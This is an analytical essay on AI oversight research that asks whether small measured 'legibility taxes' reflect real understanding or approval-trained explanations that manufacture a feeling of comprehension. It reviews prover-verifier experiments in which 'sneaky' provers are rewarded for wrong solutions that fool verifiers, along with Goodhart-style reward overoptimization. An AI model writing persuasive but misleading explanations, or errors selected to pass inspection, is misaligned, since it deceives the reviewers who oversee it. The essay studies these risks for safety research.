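# Whether Low Measured Legibility Costs Are an Artifact of Explanations Trained on Human Approval

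## The argument and what it assumes

In AI safety research, legibility is how well people can follow an AI system's output and spot its errors. A legibility requirement allows an AI system to deliver only work that people can understand to a set standard. This may reduce performance, because the best solution to a problem may be one that nobody can follow. The performance lost is called the legibility tax. Some experiments have found only a small tax. According to one argument, such findings will be misleading once AI systems are far more capable than the people who review them, because developers train AI systems to give explanations that people approve of, and people can approve of an explanation and feel that they have understood it when they haven't.

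Suppose a turbine manufacturer asks an AI system for a new blade. The system returns a pattern of internal cooling channels that no engineer could have designed, with a clear explanation of why the channels fork where they do and why the walls thin toward the tip. The company has a legibility requirement, so its engineers read the explanation, question the system, get sensible answers and approve the design. The new blade lets the turbine run 80 degrees hotter than the old one. The company then runs the same system without the requirement and gets a blade with the same 80-degree gain, so the requirement seems not to have reduced performance.

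The engineers' signatures on the approval form don't show whether they understood the design. They may have understood it well enough to catch a weak spot if there had been one. But they may only have thought they understood it because each step of the explanation sounded right. In that case, they would have approved a flawed blade just as readily, and the requirement never constrained anything. A rule that demanded real comprehension might have made the system return to a simpler blade that gains 30 degrees, with a legibility cost of 50 degrees.

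Rules like the manufacturer's are already under discussion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes legibility among its principles for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. It asks developers to build interfaces that let reviewers understand an agent's planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a stricter test for AI companies' own research. An independent auditor would question the people responsible for a piece of work, who would have to explain it without help from an AI system. Signatures like the turbine engineers' would not be enough. If the people responsible couldn't explain the work, the company would pause every release that depends on it.

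### Where the phrase comes from, and what it measures

The phrase "legibility tax" seems to come from Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024). *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* uses it for the accuracy a model lost when it was trained to write mathematical solutions that a weaker model could check. The paper cites Jan Leike's blog post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which contains the idea but not the phrase. Leike, also an author of the 2024 paper, calls any extra cost of aligning an AI system an alignment tax, and separates lost performance from development costs and delays before release. A legibility tax is a loss of performance in this sense, measured by how far the restricted system scores below the unrestricted one on some capability.

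Leike also explains why the size of such a tax matters. In a competitive market, even a 10% performance tax might drive customers to a less careful rival, but a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for automated alignment research, where the system isn't competing for customers. A finding that legibility barely reduces performance is therefore a reason to require it. But if the finding is an artifact, a company that acts on it keeps its performance and loses the oversight it thought it was getting, which is much harder to notice than a loss of performance.

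Let F be the performance of the unrestricted system, J the performance of the best work that passes the experimenters' legibility test, and C the performance of the best work that people actually understand. The measured tax is F − J and the true tax is F − C, so the measurement understates the true tax by J − C. For the turbine blade, that is 80 − 30, or 50 degrees.

J − C need not be positive. A test can also be too harsh, for instance by giving reviewers too little time, and then the measured tax overstates the true one. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their own result overstated the tax for a different reason. They had used one text both to solve the problem and to justify the answer, and having a separate model rewrite finished solutions for human readers might have reduced or eliminated the loss of accuracy.

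It is reasonable to assume by default that the true legibility tax is usually above zero. *Position Paper: Towards Transparent Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a legibility requirement restricts the search to programs that satisfy it, which limits how effective the result can be. The best legible program can therefore at most equal the best program overall. But training seldom finds the best program, with or without the requirement, so the measured tax can be zero or negative. Leike notes that training for alignment has sometimes raised benchmark scores.

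### Approval and understanding

Approval training rewards outputs because human raters, or a model imitating them, judge them good. Typically, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict which output a person would prefer. They then adjust the AI system so that its outputs score well with the reward model. This procedure doesn't test what the raters learned. The reward model is also only an approximation, and Kirchner and colleagues describe how continued training can fit the system to the reward model's mistakes when the reward model isn't robust.

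Raters can directly report felt understanding, their own sense of having understood. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people treat the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have looked into a matter enough and may stop. This shortcut is sensible when time is limited, but it allows anyone who can produce the feeling by other means to make people stop too early. Nguyen writes about manipulation by other people and by belief systems, and does not discuss approval training.

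Demonstrated understanding is what a person can do after an explanation, such as predict new cases, find errors or solve related problems. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training language models to describe their own behaviour consistently, uses a standard of this kind. By that standard, an explanation is good if it helps an outside observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, whether or not anyone likes it. Manufactured comprehension occurs when an explanation raises felt understanding or approval without a matching rise in demonstrated understanding.

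An explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't report what actually produced the output. The turbine engineers could understand why a blade stays cool from an explanation unrelated to how the system arrived at the design. This may not matter for judging the blade. Kirchner and colleagues also separate legibility from faithfulness, noting that legibility lets people verify an answer however the model reached it.

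### The four premises

The argument that a low measured tax is an artifact needs four premises.

1. The measured tax depends on a judgement that the output is legible.
2. Approval training raises that judgement faster than it raises comprehension.
3. The gap between judgement and comprehension widens as AI passes human expertise.
4. No available check removes the gap.

The full argument is a reconstruction. Several writers have stated parts of it, mostly for other purposes, and none of those named below applies it to measurements of the legibility tax.

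Premise 1 looks trivially true, since nobody can measure the legibility tax without some way of telling which work is legible, but the argument depends on the kind of judgement used. If reviewers simply report whether they followed the explanation, a persuasive explanation lowers the measured tax. If the experimenters know the right answers, they can instead measure the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as right. An explanation that leads people to accept errors then makes the work score as less legible. Premise 1, in the sense the argument needs, is therefore false for the result of any study that scores legibility entirely by what people can do. But such scoring usually needs known answers, which are scarce for work that no human could have produced.

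Herman (2017) gave an early warning about human judgement of explanations in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Herman separated descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the user. When users have a poor understanding of how the model works, their evaluations can favour explanations that fit that understanding. Herman expected this bias to build up across the field because researchers copy the methods that users rate highest.

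That is already close to premise 2. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had cautioned that explanations "optimized to placate subjective demands" could be misleading but plausible, whether or not anyone intended it. Both were writing before approval training of language models became common. The closest recent statement is in Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a possible feedback loop in which a tired overseer approves whatever reads fluently, developers count the approvals as successes, and further training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. This is a hypothesis based on research on automation and on flattery by chatbots, and the paper does not test it experimentally.

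Testing premise 2 would mean training a system on approval and measuring, before and after, how highly people rate its explanations and how well they then do on tasks that need real understanding. If both rise together, the premise is false. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran about half of such a test in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. Participants judged whether a person or an AI system had written a short text, using hints about what to look for. With hints from a model trained on another AI model's preferences, their estimated accuracy was 51.0%, where guessing would give 50%. With hints from a model trained to improve people's decisions, it was 63.7%. One likely reason for the lower figure is that the AI model whose preferences were used picked hints suggesting a human author in over 83% of cases even when the text came from an AI system.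 This is good evidence that preferred explanations aren't always useful. It isn't yet evidence for premise 2 as worded, because the preferences were a model's and the comparison doesn't show that people's approval of the hints rose.

Premise 3 turns a known problem into a prediction. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises a version of this worry about science: AI systems might produce theories that predict experiments extremely well but that no human can comprehend, so people would need AI to explain the theories as well as to find them. Those explanations would be very hard to check independently. However, this dependence doesn't by itself show that the gap between approval and comprehension grows, since more capable systems might also be better teachers.

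*Informed oversight*, an article on rewarding an agent whose work one can't fully assess, points out that the overseer's reward can be a poor guide even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. If so, the problem can start before AI surpasses human experts, and premise 3 needs evidence that the gap is growing, rather than just that it exists. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before any single piece is too difficult for an expert to assess. Both volume and difficulty would widen the gap, but hiring more reviewers helps only with volume.

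Premise 3 would be falsified if researchers applied the same approval training to increasingly capable models, kept the reviewers' expertise fixed, and found that the gap stayed flat or shrank. Nobody can directly grade work beyond all human expertise, so a practical test would use reviewers who know less than the best experts and have those experts do the grading. How far the result applies to work that no expert can grade is a matter of judgement.

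Premise 4 is that no working check exists, so a single one would refute it, and there are several candidates. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Shu and colleagues' method recovered a good part of what preference training had failed to deliver, though it required 21,263 human decisions on texts whose true authorship the researchers knew. Some tasks have a verification asymmetry, where checking an answer takes far less effort than finding it. Some outputs are independently checkable artifacts, such as formal proofs, which a simple trusted procedure can verify without an explanation.

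The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose are meant to test comprehension itself. Rehearsed answers don't count, and the auditors consider whether the team understood the work when it approved it. A company wouldn't need to audit every project. If a quarter of its projects would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, although at a failure rate of 5% it would take 90. For the turbine blade, an honest audit would only have to establish that nobody understood the cooling channels. But an auditor has to understand the work to judge the answers, and the proposal lets auditors use AI to learn about it beforehand. If that AI has had the same approval training, the auditor may share the engineers' illusion of understanding.

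### A strong conclusion and a weak one

People who accept an argument like this may draw either a weak or a strong conclusion from it. The weak conclusion is that a low measured tax understates the true tax, and the strong one is that it is no evidence of a low true tax. The difference matters a lot in practice. If experimenters knew that J − C for turbine blades never exceeds 10 degrees, a measured tax of zero would still mean the true tax was at most 10 degrees, and the company could decide on that basis.

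A finding supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The strong conclusion therefore means that experimenters would measure a low tax about as often if the true tax were high as if it were low. This requires that practically any design can win approval, however little of it the engineers understand. The low measurement would also not be evidence that the true tax is high, although it is easy to make that inference by mistake.

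The four premises as worded don't establish the strong conclusion. Under premise 2, approval rises faster than comprehension, but comprehension may rise too, so engineers can learn something from an explanation while overestimating how much they learned. Under premise 3, the gap grows, but experimenters can correct for a growing gap if they know its size. Under premise 4, a check that fails to remove the gap might still measure it. The strong conclusion therefore also requires that nobody can put a useful bound on J − C at the level of capability in question. The weak conclusion requires much less: a study whose test of legibility responds to approval, an approval-trained system whose explanations won more approval than people's learning from them justified, and no check in that study that detected the difference.

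## How the legibility tax has been measured

Two studies have measured the legibility tax under that name. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found a loss of roughly 20 percentage points of accuracy on school mathematics, while Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, reported a loss of 0.1 points on the same kind of problem. Neither team rewarded its models for human approval, so neither result is a direct example of the artifact that the argument predicts. But in both experiments a model judged legibility during training, and much of the difference between the results comes from the teams' different criteria for a legible solution.

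### Provers and verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues took their definition of legibility from the theory of interactive proofs, the part of computer science that studies how a weak party can check the claims of a strong one. In their experiment the strong party is a prover, a language model that writes solutions to mathematics problems. The weak party is a verifier, usually a much smaller model, which reads a problem with a proposed solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. A prover is perfectly legible to a verifier if two conditions hold:

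- Completeness: for every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: whenever any prover of the same model family writes an incorrect solution, the verifier rejects it.

Let h be the prover and s any prover in its family. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if z is a correct solution to problem x and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's verdict. Completeness requires that correct(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every x. Soundness requires that, for every x and every s, v(x, s(x)) = 0 whenever correct(x, s(x)) = 0.

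Oversight depends mostly on soundness. A verifier that accepts everything is complete for any prover that is always right, but it has no soundness. Neural networks never achieve perfect completeness or soundness, and nobody can test every possible prover, so the experimenters aimed for a high acceptance rate on good solutions and a low false positive rate against a limited set of attacks.

Training ran in rounds on school problems with known answers. In each round, the experimenters trained a new verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier provers. They then trained the prover by reinforcement learning. Half the time, they told the prover to be helpful and rewarded correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. The other half, they told it to be sneaky and rewarded incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. The sneaky solutions went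 into the next verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round tended to fail in the next.

The reward that worked best put the verifier's score ahead of correctness. The prover wrote a batch of solutions to each problem, and every solution that scored below the batch average got −1, whether or not it was correct. A solution that scored above the average earned the difference if it suited the prover's role (correct for a helpful prover, incorrect for a sneaky one) and lost the difference if it didn't. Training went worse when the experimenters put correctness first. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to find mistakes.

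Kirchner and colleagues also proved that, when the verifier commits to its strategy first, the game has an equilibrium if and only if completeness and soundness hold. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Language models are a much narrower class, and training doesn't reliably find equilibria, so the theorem gives a reason to use the game but doesn't guarantee the result.

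### The test on people

For comparison, the researchers trained another prover on correctness alone, with no verifier. It became the most accurate model in the study, but its solutions were the hardest to follow. They grew longer as the model began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right.

To measure the effect on readers, the researchers showed solutions to 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct, without scratch paper or a calculator. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so someone who approved everything would have scored 50%. The contractors' pay didn't depend on their accuracy, and they got no feedback on it. The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

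As the correctness-only training went on, the contractors became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model itself couldn't reliably solve. OpenAI's own summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on heavily optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. With the helpful prover, the contractors instead got faster and more accurate from round to round, and by the end they judged its solutions about as well as they had judged the starting model's.

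The helpful prover was less accurate than the correctness-only one, however. According to OpenAI, it kept half of the improvement that training on correctness alone had produced, and Kim and Lee put the two accuracies at 60% and 80%. That difference of 20 points is the legibility tax. (Taken together, the figures imply that the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.)

The simple objection about persuasive explanations doesn't apply to this number, because the contractors judged whether each solution was correct and the researchers knew the answer. Training also never used the contractors' judgements. The prover learned to satisfy a small model, and the researchers were surprised that the benefit carried over to the contractors.

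However, none of the solutions in the test came from the sneaky prover, so the wrong ones contained ordinary mistakes. Soundness concerns mistakes that training has selected because they pass inspection. For human readers, the only evidence on those comes from an earlier pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues themselves call potentially flawed. Ten contractors with a minute per solution judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell as the prover's training went on. If that finding is real, a prover can learn to write errors that people miss even while its helpful solutions become easier to check. The 20 points are the legibility tax for helping people catch ordinary errors, and nobody knows how large the tax would be for making them equally good at catching selected ones.

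### What changes with a different judge

The size of the verifier made a large difference at the extremes. Training went much the same way with verifiers that had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier at a ten-thousandth made training unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover gave strong accuracy but poor legibility, and it didn't become harder to fool from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed the problems at both extremes, and their human data on the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot.

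In the equal-sized case, the prover was accurate and training had pushed its solutions towards high verifier scores, but people found the solutions hard to follow. An experimenter who used those scores to measure legibility would probably have recorded a misleadingly small tax.

Another variant, "iterative goodharting", dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. It is named after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kirchner and colleagues compare this variant to ordinary training against a reward model, and it is the closest their study comes to approval training. In each round, they let the prover exploit the verifier until fewer than one in five of the prover's answers were correct, then added its solutions to the next verifier's training data. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit. Human accuracy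 on the solutions didn't change significantly over three rounds, and the researchers concluded that they didn't have enough evidence that the variant improves legibility for people.

This result also comes from the pilot, so it is weak evidence in either direction. The study found that training against a small verifier helped the contractors when correctness was part of the reward, but it provides no good evidence that this training helped them when the verifier's score was the entire reward.

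The 20-point estimate may also be too high. The researchers used one text for both solving and explaining, which alone may have reduced accuracy. The 45-second limit may also have made the correctness-only solutions look less legible than they were. Somebody with ten minutes, a pencil and a calculator might have followed many of the longer ones well enough to find the errors. If so, a more accurate model would have met the same standard. Extra time and tools wouldn't help with the late solutions that were unintelligible.

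The comparison also depends on when the baseline's training stops. An earlier version of the correctness-only prover would have been less accurate but easier to read, and it might have matched the helpful prover in both accuracy and legibility. Kirchner and colleagues considered this and knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. Their problems were easy, with fairly standard solutions, so the figure may not apply to harder problems.

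### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kim and Lee used separate models to solve problems and explain the solutions. They trained a solver on correctness alone, starting from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open chat model. They then kept the solver fixed and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller verifier would accept. A sneaky translator, which also received the true answer, was rewarded for convincing solutions that ended in a wrong answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. Their version of the older method, which used a single prover, reached 22.3%.

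The design almost guarantees the near-zero loss. The translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, and training penalizes any translation that ends differently. In testing, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Copying the answer preserves the solver's accuracy, whatever explanation the translator writes. The result shows that a separate explanation needn't make the answer less accurate, but it doesn't measure the quality of the explanation.

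Kim and Lee call a translator faithful when its answer matches the solver's. This is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, since the translator may reach the same answer by steps the solver never took.

They looked at sample outputs, without testing them on people, and found that the translations became shorter and more structured over eight rounds of training. One of their examples shows why that isn't enough. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. Before training, the translator multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, then added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, it gave the 42 and the 126, left out the addition and ended with 168. The sneaky translator from the same round gave the same two numbers and ended with 126. The written steps are the same in both cases, so they support the right answer no better than the wrong one,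 although anyone can supply the missing sum in a problem this easy.

The training also requires someone to know which answers are correct. In the version of the game that Kim and Lee analyse mathematically, a translator that keeps the solver's answer earns more reward the more convincing it is, even when that answer is wrong. They acknowledge in their proof that when the solver is wrong, both translators are working to trick the verifier. Their solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems, so this would happen often.

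The reward they actually used avoids this by looking up the true answer. The translator writes several versions of each solution, and the experimenters measure how far each version's verifier score lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. For a version that keeps the solver's answer and scores above average by v′, the reward is

(2c − 1) × v′

where c is 1 if the solver was right and 0 if it was wrong. The reward is therefore +v′ when the answer is right and −v′ when it is wrong. Without correctness labels nobody could compute c, and a convincing error would earn as much as a convincing truth.

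Even with labels, the formula discourages convincing errors less than it appears to. Every version that scores below average gets a flat −2, whether or not the solver was right. If the solver is wrong and four versions score 1, 1, −1 and −1, their rewards are −1, −1, −2 and −2. The two more convincing versions still get the higher reward, which matters because the training method compares versions within a group. In groups of four, the size used in the experiment, no version can score more than about 1.7 above average, so versions above the average always get a higher reward than those below it. The verifier's training works against this, since it learns from labelled examples to give wrong solutions low scores.

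The 22.3% for the older method, which at face value implies a legibility tax of almost 35 points, also needs caution. Kim and Lee used different models, changed the reward and the training algorithm, and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They also note that their single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may be a main cause of its low accuracy.

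Under a legibility requirement, a translation that nobody can follow ought to count as a failure. Nobody has measured what share of the translations of correct answers people can properly check. If it were 80%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the system would deliver correct and understandable solutions to 45.5% of the problems, and the tax would be 11.5 points. With a separate translator, any legibility tax will show up in that share and hardly at all in the accuracy that Kim and Lee reported.

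### The cost of readable reasoning

Most other measurements from 2025 and 2026 concern chains of thought, the text in which a language model reasons before it answers. Developers want to monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour, and several teams have measured what is lost by keeping it readable, usually without calling the loss a legibility tax. They test legibility in very different ways. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, criticise earlier work for defining legibility inconsistently.

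The crudest test of legibility is whether a chain of thought stays in one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned to reason from rewards for correct answers and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This lowered performance slightly, with mathematics about the same and coding slightly worse. The finished R1 scored higher than the earlier model on AIME, an American mathematics competition (79.8% against 77.9%), and lower on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). R1 had also had a good deal of other training, so those differences don't isolate the effect of readability.

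Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, found a larger legibility tax. They got models to reason in the user's language by starting the chain of thought with a sentence in that language. On AIME problems in eleven languages, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's share of reasoning in the requested language from 46% to 98% and lowered its accuracy from 26% to 17%. The model's accuracy did not fall on easier school problems.

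Qi and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the legibility tax shrinks as models grow. On AIME, a 32-billion-parameter model lost a third of its accuracy, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family lost half. But on graduate-level science questions, the larger model in another family lost 26% of its accuracy and the smaller one lost 12%.

The legibility tax can also be negative. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model could use only Chinese when the question was in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points on one set of mathematics problems and rose on another. A chain of thought can be in a single language and still make no sense, so these studies measure the tax for only a small part of legibility.

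Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used a test closer to real checking. They deleted the final answer from a chain of thought and asked another AI model, GPT-4o mini, to infer it from the remaining text, once with the original question in view and once without. If both attempts gave the same answer, the reasoning counted as sufficient. Training on correct answers alone made reasoning less sufficient on 17 of 40 tasks. When the researchers added rewards for sufficiency and for reasoning that affected the model's answer, both properties improved and accuracy matched that of training on correct answers alone, so the measured tax was about zero.

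That result is encouraging, but Yu and colleagues call their measure permissive because reasoning can pass while leaving out necessary steps. They also trained the model on that measure. On tasks where ordinary training had left the reasoning unused and unclear, they found that models did about as well when they learned to answer without reasoning. These tasks don't need reasoning, so requiring it to be legible can't hurt performance much on them.

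Roytburg and colleagues tested legibility by giving weak models partial chains of thought from 12 stronger ones and counting how often the weak models then reached the right answer. The more accurate of the 12 tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and helpfulness. The most accurate model, at 81%, ranked 11th for helpfulness, while a model with 70% accuracy ranked first. The models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show what any one of them would lose under a legibility requirement.

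In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, on summaries of them, on explanations written afterwards, and on correct derivations generated by a program. R1's chains of thought gave the best accuracy in three of the four models, and the program's derivations were among the worst training material. But when people rated how well they understood the reasoning, the median was 3.46 out of 5 for R1's chains of thought and 4.56 for the derivations. The study had 100 raters, 25 for each kind of text.

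*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a Gemini model to judge whether a human could follow the reasoning. R1 scored 99.2% for legibility, and all five models in the study scored above 97%. The questions differed from those Bhambri and colleagues used, and the scoring guide doesn't penalize long-windedness or wrong turns, which may have lowered the human readers' ratings. A company that applied the AI judge's standard would reject almost nothing and find almost no tax, but it might well find a substantial tax if it used the human readers' ratings instead. Neither study tested whether readers could find an error in the text.

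In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue that some cost is unavoidable. They define language drift as the average difference, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the probability distribution of the reasoning and answers that people would write and the distribution of those that the model writes. They prove that when reward depends only on the final answer, any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach, and that loosening the limit enough would allow a higher reward.

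The theorem shows less about legibility than it seems to, because its definition of drift covers a model's answers as well as its reasoning. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that wrote exactly like a person but always gave the best answer would have infinite drift. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can lie entirely in the answers. They reply that if a model followed ordinary human reasoning with a correct answer on problems people usually get wrong, its words would no longer mean what they used to. They also don't establish how steep the trade-off is, so the theorem is compatible with a tax too small to notice.

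| Study | Performance lost | Judge of legibility | Did the method optimize for that judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | About 20 points on school mathematics | Small verifier in training, then contractors with 45 seconds | Yes for the verifier, no for the contractors |
| Kim and Lee | 0.1 points on school mathematics | Small verifier, no people | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | Slight, mainly in coding | Share of words in the target language | Yes |
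| Qi and colleagues | 26% to 17% on AIME for one 32-billion model | Language detector | No, an opening sentence steered the language |
| *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* | 5.6 points on one test, a gain on another | None beyond the one-language rule | No, the rule applied while the model was writing |
| Yu and colleagues | About zero | GPT-4o mini, working from the reasoning | Yes |
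| Roytburg and colleagues | No tax measured, correlation of −0.39 across models | Weak models continuing the reasoning | No |
| Bhambri and colleagues | Lower accuracy with more readable training text in three of four models | Ratings by 100 people | No |
| Emmons and colleagues | No tax measured | Gemini model with a scoring guide | No |

The smallest losses come from teams that trained models on their own test of legibility, apart from a few tests where forcing the language did no harm. This would be expected if low taxes are artifacts, but it could also be because training gives a model the chance to adapt. Qi and colleagues instead used one sentence to push models into an unfamiliar way of reasoning, which should cause larger losses. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a second judge that had no part in the training. Of the teams in the table that trained for legibility,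 only Kirchner and colleagues then tested human readers, and they found the largest loss.

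## How approval training could make the tax look small

When a model has learned to pass a legibility test, the test may be easier than the experimenters intended. How much this lowers the measured tax depends on how lenient the test is and how steeply performance falls as real legibility rises.

Asking reviewers whether they approve of an output can't test what Kirchner and colleagues call soundness, the rejection of incorrect solutions. Suppose the turbine manufacturer defines legibility as the share of errors in a design that its engineers would catch. It can't observe that share directly, so it asks the engineers to estimate it. Let T(l) be the true tax at a required legibility of l. T rises with l because a stricter requirement rules out more designs. If the engineers' estimate exceeds the real share by b, a design with a real legibility of only l − b will pass. A system that gives up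 no more performance than it has to will deliver such a design, so

measured tax = T(l − b)

and the measurement misses T(l) − T(l − b), which is the gap J − C at that requirement.

In an invented example, T rises in a straight line from 0 points at a legibility of 0.60 to 20 points at 0.90, and the company requires 0.90. If b is 0.15, designs pass at a real legibility of 0.75, and the measured tax is 10 points instead of 20. For a stronger model, suppose T rises from 0 points at 0.60 to 30 at 0.90, but the model also writes more persuasive explanations, so b is 0.25. Its designs pass at 0.65, and the measured tax is 5 points. An experimenter comparing the two models would report that the tax had halved, although the real tax of meeting the requirement had risen from 20 points to 30.

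If b reaches 0.30, designs pass at a real legibility of 0.60, where the tax is zero, so the measured tax is zero however high T is at 0.90. The strong conclusion depends on this situation. Raising the bar only partly solves the problem, because the engineers' estimate can't go above 1.00. With a b of 0.25, even a design that they feel certain about has a real legibility of only 0.75, so the company could measure a tax of at most 15 points for the stronger model.

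The shape of T matters as much as b. If the tax is zero up to a legibility of 0.85 and rises to the full 20 points between 0.85 and 0.90, a b of 0.05 is enough to hide all of it. If the best design is also easy to understand, T is zero throughout and b doesn't distort the measurement, although the engineers are still overconfident. The example assumed that b is positive and grows with capability, but neither follows from the formula.

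### Selecting for approval

Selecting explanations by how much people approve of them can make b positive. Suppose approval is the sum of comprehension, meaning what readers learn, and persuasiveness, meaning everything else that makes them approve, such as fluency or a confident tone. Suppose also that the two are independent and normally distributed across explanations, with standard deviations (also invented) of 1 for comprehension and 2 for persuasiveness. The variances add, so approval has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24.

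A developer generates 16 explanations of a design and keeps the one that people approve of most. Approval here is the sum of comprehension, with variance 1, and persuasiveness, which is independent and has variance 4, so its standard deviation is about 2.24. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so approval rises by about 3.95. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for how such a gain divides between the quality one wants and independent noise. The wanted quality's share is its variance divided by the total variance, which here is one fifth. Comprehension therefore rises by about 0.79 and persuasiveness by about 3.16.

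Comprehension keeps rising with more selection on approval, but more slowly than approval does. Choosing the most approved of 1,000 explanations raises approval by about 7.25 and comprehension by about 1.45, so anyone who reads the rise in approval as a rise in comprehension overestimates it fivefold. The gap grows with more selection, but readers still learn more than they would from an explanation picked at random. Selecting on comprehension directly would raise it by 1.77 with only 16 candidates. An experimenter who knew the two standard deviations could divide the approval gain by five to get an unbiased estimate of what readers had learned. In this model, approval training inflates approval, as premise 2 says, but the strong conclusion is false.

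Real approval training usually adjusts the model by reinforcement learning instead of picking among finished explanations. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods gave a similar relationship between the score being optimized and the score that mattered. They also found that the simple formula was too optimistic. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human raters, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized against the small ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. When they picked the best of n outputs, it followed the curve

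R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized and original models, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond α/β the outputs are worse than before any optimization. Independent normal noise can't produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to optimization pushing outputs away from the kind that the small reward models had learned to judge.

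Their experiment covers the gap between a reward model and the ratings it imitates. It leaves out the gap between those ratings and what raters really want, which they treat as a separate source of error. Both gaps can affect an explanation trained on approval.

### When comprehension and persuasion compete

Comprehension and persuasiveness may not be independent. The engineers have an hour to read about the new blade, so including a paragraph on when its channels clog means leaving out one that makes the design sound inevitable. Among explanations of the same length, the more persuasive ones may therefore tend to be less informative.

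Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the formula to cases where the goal and the discrepancy are correlated. With the standard deviations above and a correlation of r, comprehension's share of the approval gain is

(1 + 2r) / (5 + 4r)

For the best of 16 explanations, this gives:

| Correlation between comprehension and persuasiveness | Gain in approval | Gain in comprehension |
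|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 4.67 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 3.95 | 0.79 |
| −0.5 | 3.06 | 0 |
| −0.75 | 2.50 | −0.62 |

If persuasiveness and comprehension have a correlation of −0.5, selecting for approval does not improve readers' understanding, and below that it reduces it. Majka and El-Mhamdi state their result for goals that vary more than the discrepancy, where the share is always positive. The share can reach zero here only because persuasiveness varies more than comprehension. A positive correlation is also plausible, since a well-organized explanation is easier to learn from and more pleasant to read. So the argument depends on a correlation that researchers would have to measure for each kind of explanation.

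In other models, the competition is over a fixed budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider an agent whose reward covers only some of the things a person cares about, where more of one means less of another. They prove that if optimization converges, everything outside the reward ends at its lowest possible level, because the agent could score higher by moving any resources left in an unrewarded attribute to a rewarded one. In the turbine blade example, if raters never give credit for a list of ways the design could fail, the list eventually disappears.

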